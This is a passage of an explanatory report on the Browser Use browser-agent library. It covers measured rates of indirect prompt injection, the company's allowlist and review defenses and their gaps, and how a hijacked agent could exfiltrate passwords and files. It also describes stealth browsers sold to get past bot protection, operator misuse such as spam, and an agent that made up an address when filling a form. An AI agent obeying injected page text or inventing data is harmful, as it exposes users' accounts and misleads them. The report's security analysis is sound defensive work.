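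Attack success rates also differed widely between models in a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks on agents operating a computer succeeded in 1.1% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing a small open model with a strong commercial one therefore probably removes most of the risk from copied attacks, but much less of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

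In these experiments, the researchers planted every attack and sent the agent to it, so their percentages are the chance that an attack works once the agent meets it, not how often attacks happen to users. The chance of meeting one matters just as much. Suppose one page in 100,000 contains an attack that works half the time. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a month would then fall for one about every 17 years. If the figure were one page in 1,000, it would happen about every two months. Attackers can also choose the sites that agents visit most, which would make an average across the whole web misleading.

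### The company's defenses in version 1.0

Browser Use told Shapira's team that protection against prompt injection needs several layers, such as allowlists and accounts with limited rights. The documentation for version 1.0.8 follows this approach. Developers can now tie a password to one domain, so the library's typing function enters it only there. This would have stopped the ARIMLABS demonstration as the researchers ran it. The allowlist also works at more points than before. The browser itself usually blocks links and redirects to forbidden addresses, and the library clears any tab that ends up on one.

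After each run, the model that did the task also reviews the record and reports whether it detected a prompt injection. The report could prompt a user to change a stolen password, but it comes too late to prevent the theft. A model that missed an attack during the task may also miss it in the review. Shapira and colleagues proposed a stricter check, in which a separate model sees only the user's task and the next action, and decides whether to allow that action before it runs. Because this model never reads the page, text on the page can't mislead it directly. The check would add delay and perhaps many interruptions, since Zhang and colleagues recorded 43 false alarms in 60 runs with a similar guard.

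These defenses reduce the chance of some attacks, but model-written Python increases the damage a successful attack can do. With the old set of actions, a hijacked agent could click, type and open addresses, which was already enough to steal a file. In version 1.0, it can write a program that, unless the developer isolates it, can search the computer for keys and documents and send them out without going through the browser. The company acknowledges that the model's code can read the passwords a developer supplies as secrets, and that screenshots can show them after they are typed.

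The allowlist misses most of these direct connections, and it also doesn't filter the data that a permitted page exchanges with other sites in the background. The company accurately describes it as a guard for "an aligned model". It helps while the model is trying to follow the rules, but after a successful injection the model is no longer trying to follow them.

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues that developers should enforce safety limits in code and build specialized agents instead of general ones. Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate too high for an agent with access to somebody's bank and email. Vardanyan founded a competing browser-agent company, FillApp, and so has an interest in this conclusion. An agent built this way can do fewer things, which is what Zunic warns against in the "bitter lesson" posts. But Browser Use's own description of the allowlist supports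 much of Vardanyan's argument, because it leaves real isolation to something outside the agent.

The company recommends running untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine. This can protect the user's files, but not any account the agent is logged in to, because the agent can still use those logins. The riskiest setting is probably the one that attaches the agent to the user's open Chrome window, with all its logins. The allowlist is also weaker in this mode because the browser itself doesn't block forbidden pages. A hijacked agent could steal much less if it ran in a fresh browser and used a separate account with few rights.

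## The record of real use, from GitHub growth and Manus to misuse

How much these weaknesses matter depends partly on how many people run Browser Use, but there is no direct count of users. The company and its investors usually quote its star count on GitHub, the site where developers publish and share code. Ecosyste.ms and Star History's *browser-use/browser-use*, which track open-source projects, and webscraping.app, a directory of scraping tools, recorded the total on particular days. The March 2025 figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Browser Use raises $17M to help steer AI agents through the internet* (2025).

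| Date | Stars | Average gain per week since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 3,254 | about 440 (since 31 October) | Ecosyste.ms |
| 23 March 2025 | over 50,000 | about 3,600 | SiliconANGLE |
| 28 January 2026 | 77,321 | about 600 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 15 May 2026 | 93,900 | about 1,100 | Star History |
| 1 December 2026 | 122,400 | about 1,000 | webscraping.app |

A star is a kind of bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add with a click, without installing anything. The total also includes people who tried the library once and gave up. The table therefore measures attention, though attention does bring in users. When a reader of the February 2025 *Launch HN* thread asked how Browser Use differed from a competitor's library, the first reply mentioned that Browser Use had many more stars.

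Downloads are closer to actual use. A leaderboard of Python packages lists 3,126,608 downloads of the library in 30 days, and the star count beside that figure dates it to about February 2026. However, PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to browser-use* warns that download counts may include automated builds and mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of packages. If a company's test system reinstalls the library after every code change, a team that makes 50 changes a day would produce 1,500 downloads a month from one deployment, and about 2,000 such teams could account for the whole figure.

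The best evidence of working deployments comes from a handful of named customers. On its blog, Browser Use describes how Vesta's agents check government lists for mortgage lenders, collect county tax bills and save each page as a PDF in the loan file. Composio, which connects AI agents to other software, runs every task in its browser tool on a Browser Use agent. These accounts show that people use the product for paid work, but they are little evidence of how well it usually works, because Browser Use chose the customers and published the accounts itself.

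Early users had mixed results. In the launch thread, one developer couldn't get the library's introductory example to work, but then tried a far more complex task for their job, and it succeeded in a few tests. Another gave the agent strict instructions for filling in a form, but when it had no address to enter, it made up "123 Main St."

### Y Combinator, the Cloud and the seed round

The founders met at a hacker house at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, according to Astasia Myers's *Unlocking the web for AI agents*. Myers is a partner at Felicis, the venture capital firm that later led their seed round. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies and coaches them for a few months, lists Browser Use in its Winter 2025 batch in its profile of the company.

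In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator. Four days later Müller and Zunic launched Browser Use Cloud, which they presented as the open-source alternative. In their launch post on Y Combinator's site, they wrote that users had been asking for a hosted version since Operator appeared. The hosted version cost $30 a month, which the founders called significantly less than Operator. A Hacker News reader pointed out that the $30 bought only $30 worth of credits.

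The launch post also lists four problems the founders had heard about from users. One is that websites often detect bots, and the post presents the Cloud as the solution. Getting past bot detection was therefore part of the paid product from the start.

The $17 million seed round followed in March, when Browser Use had five employees. Besides Felicis, the investors included A Capital, Nexus Ventures, Y Combinator and Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham. Myers's case for investing was that much business software either has no API (an interface that lets one program give another instructions directly) or has one that can't do everything a person can do on the website. An agent that can use the website doesn't need the API. The mortgage and compliance customers fit this argument well. Myers also expected the vast majority of web traffic to come from machines soon, a forecast that favors the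 investment.

In his announcement of the round, Zunic claimed that more than 15,000 developers were "actively using and contributing to our tools." Nearly all of them must have been users rather than contributors, because Star History counted only 334 contributors more than a year later. The figure is still probably a better guide to how many people were working with the library that spring than the 50,000 stars cited in the same announcement.

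### Manus

Two weeks before the funding news, Browser Use turned up in Manus, a general-purpose agent that the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released as a preview in early March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus could screen résumés, plan a trip or analyze stocks from a basic instruction. Its demonstration video went viral, and people scrambled for a limited supply of invitations. Many compared it with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose inexpensive model had alarmed Silicon Valley in January.

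Manus's makers had said little about how it worked. Then a user on X called Jian got the code running in its sandbox, the isolated computer on which it carried out tasks, by asking Manus for it. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reported that this code indicated that Manus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use.

Yichao Ji, the chief scientist of Manus, confirmed the basic design and said the sandbox code was only lightly disguised and received commands from the agents. Users dealt only with the executor agent, while other agents handled planning and knowledge in the background. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the team had trained further. Ji also acknowledged that Manus wouldn't exist without open-source software. In a system like this, Browser Use would supply the connection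 to the web, but not the models or the planning.

SiliconANGLE credited Manus with making more people aware of the library, but the star counts don't show how much difference it made. In late January, more than a month before Manus appeared, the founders' launch post gave a total of 25,000 stars across their projects, over 20,000 more than the library had five weeks earlier. The next 25,000 or so took about eight weeks, a period that included the Manus launch. The comparison is rough because the January total covers more than one project, but the library was clearly growing very fast before Manus launched. Operator, the Cloud launch and Y Combinator also brought publicity in the same few months, so it is hard to separate their effects from that of Manus.

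In November 2025 Manus introduced Browser Operator, a feature that lets its agent work in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user has a subscription or is logged in. It is unclear whether the feature uses Browser Use, or whether Manus still uses the library. The MIT license lets a company put the code into a commercial product without announcing it. Manus's use became known because a user asked for the code, and other products may contain the library without outsiders knowing.

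### Selling browsers that pass as people

Many websites try to block automated programs, and their filters can stop a browser agent even when its user has a right to use the site. Zunic, writing in the launch thread as gregpr07, gave the example of a compliance company that had to work with a painful system from 2001. The company wanted an agent to log in, search and download its data.

*Stealth browsers that websites treat as a person* advertises that Browser Use's Cloud browsers get through on 90.5% of visits to 100 bot-protected sites, compared with 3% for an ordinary automated Chrome and between 73.5% and 82% for six competitors. The company ran the test and chose the sites, which its benchmark summary describes as "100 sites we passed before." A company should beat its competitors on sites it has already entered, so its first place means little. The competitors' scores may be more informative.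 If the results are even roughly right, all seven services get past these defenses on most visits, and a site owner can no longer count on the defenses to stop a visitor who is willing to pay.

Disguising the agent can also account for most of the bill. Traffic through home internet connections costs $5 a gigabyte, so an agent that loads 200 megabytes of pages in an hour would cost $1 for traffic and $0.06 for the browser.

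Website owners objected in the launch thread. One reader wrote that AI agents had caused a surge in scraping, the bulk copying of web pages by programs, and that many ignored conventions scrapers had followed for two decades. These include limits on how fast a program requests pages and robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should not access. Owners were paying for the extra traffic and sometimes had outages.

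Müller, replying as MagMueller, agreed that some hosting services had seen their costs rise by 100% to 1,000%. The library could reduce the burden by not loading images and videos, but the team hadn't built that yet. Müller also argued that agents differ from bots because an agent acts for a particular user and might bring the website revenue. Müller added that sites that really didn't want agents would find new ways to stop them.

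Readers objected to this. One compared it to telling a burglary victim to buy a better security system. Zunic answered that a business built on extracting data from unwilling websites would probably fail because those sites would eventually find a way to block it, and predicted that agents would end up paying for data. Another commenter asked for an easy way for administrators to recognize and block Browser Use.

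Zunic's answer is in tension with what the company did next. It now ranks itself by how often it gets into sites that try to keep programs out, and it has invited readers of its blog to "bypass Cloudflare, or any other anti-bot protection." Many websites pay Cloudflare to filter their visitors. Some of those sites would surely welcome an agent acting for a real customer, but a success rate on protected sites doesn't distinguish welcome visits from unwelcome ones.

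An agent could instead identify itself. Amazon's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* calls the usual workarounds brittle and expensive, and objects that they bypass controls website owners intended. Amazon's browser service supports Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard under which the agent attaches a cryptographic credential to every request. The website can then check who is responsible for the agent and decide whether to admit it.

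Browserbase, one of the six competitors, offers both approaches. In *Stealth just got a huge upgrade* (2025), the company announced that selected customers could pass through Cloudflare officially, as signed agents. It also promised better coverage of the hardest bot defenses and in-house CAPTCHA solvers. A vendor has reason to offer both, because a website that can recognize an agent can also refuse it.

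The underlying disagreement is over whether the user or the website's owner decides if a program may act for the user. The user has a strong claim when the agent is retrieving a company's own records from an old system. The claim is much weaker on a public website whose owner pays to serve every page the agent loads and gets nothing in return.

### Misuse by the operator

In the prompt injection experiments, an attacker turned the agent against its user. A user can also cause harm with an agent that is working as designed.

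The demonstration at the top of the library's documentation shows an agent finding a free driving test slot, handling the CAPTCHA and booking it. This saves a learner an afternoon of reloading a page, but a reseller could give the same instruction to hundreds of agents and take the slots before any learner saw them. The clicks would look the same in both cases. Browser Use offers more than 1,000 browsers at once and doesn't charge extra for running them in parallel.

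Spam also differs from ordinary use in scale. Müller said in the launch thread that the library worked well for sending friend requests and answering messages on LinkedIn. A few such requests are ordinary networking, but an operator could send thousands. A browser that looks like a different person at home is also an obvious tool for creating fake accounts. These could cost Browser Use itself money, since it gives new customers a dollar of free credit, limited to one offer per person.

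The library has few barriers to this kind of use, and its license permits any purpose. According to Browser Use's documentation, the automatic review after each run reports prompt injections and whether a website blocked the agent, but has no category for harmful tasks. A refusal would have to come from the language model, which the operator chooses. The company offers large customers human approval of sensitive steps and a log of every action. These controls help customers supervise their own agents but don't protect websites from customers who misuse the agents.

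The company could close the account of someone who broke the Cloud's own terms of service, but it could not stop someone from running the free library on their own computer. Even in the Cloud, the company may know very little about a customer. It announced on its blog that people could pay in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, with no sign-up or credit card, using a crypto wallet as the account.

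MIT's AI Agent Index found almost no safety documentation from the company. It lists no safety framework, technical guardrails, risk evaluations or outside testing. Users can pause or stop an agent, but the index found no actions that require a user's approval. It also found no sign that agents identify themselves to websites or to the people they deal with. The index infers from the company's promise to bypass "any captcha or anti-bot systems" that its agents probably don't obey robots.txt, but it doesn't report testing this.

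The researchers credit the company for complying with SOC 2, a common standard for how businesses protect customer data, and for having a process for reporting vulnerabilities, though neither addresses what customers do to other people's websites.

The entry has gaps. It lists no benchmark results, although the company had been advertising its WebVoyager score since December 2024. It also lists no reported vulnerabilities, although the allowlist flaw has had a CVE number since 2025, and it doesn't count the allowlist as a guardrail. The researchers may therefore have missed something where the entry reads "None found."

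The entry also lists no incidents, and the same caution applies. The product could clearly help a spammer or a ticket reseller, and the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that such abuse is rare. The owner of a website flooded with fake accounts would see what looked like ordinary browsers on home connections, and would have trouble identifying the tool behind them. Browser Use is in a better position to find out. Its Cloud console shows customers a record of their agents' sessions, and the library by default sends the company anonymized statistics that include the addresses each agent visited. The number of Cloud accounts the company has closed for abuse, and the reasons, would be much better evidence than the lack of incidents in the Index.
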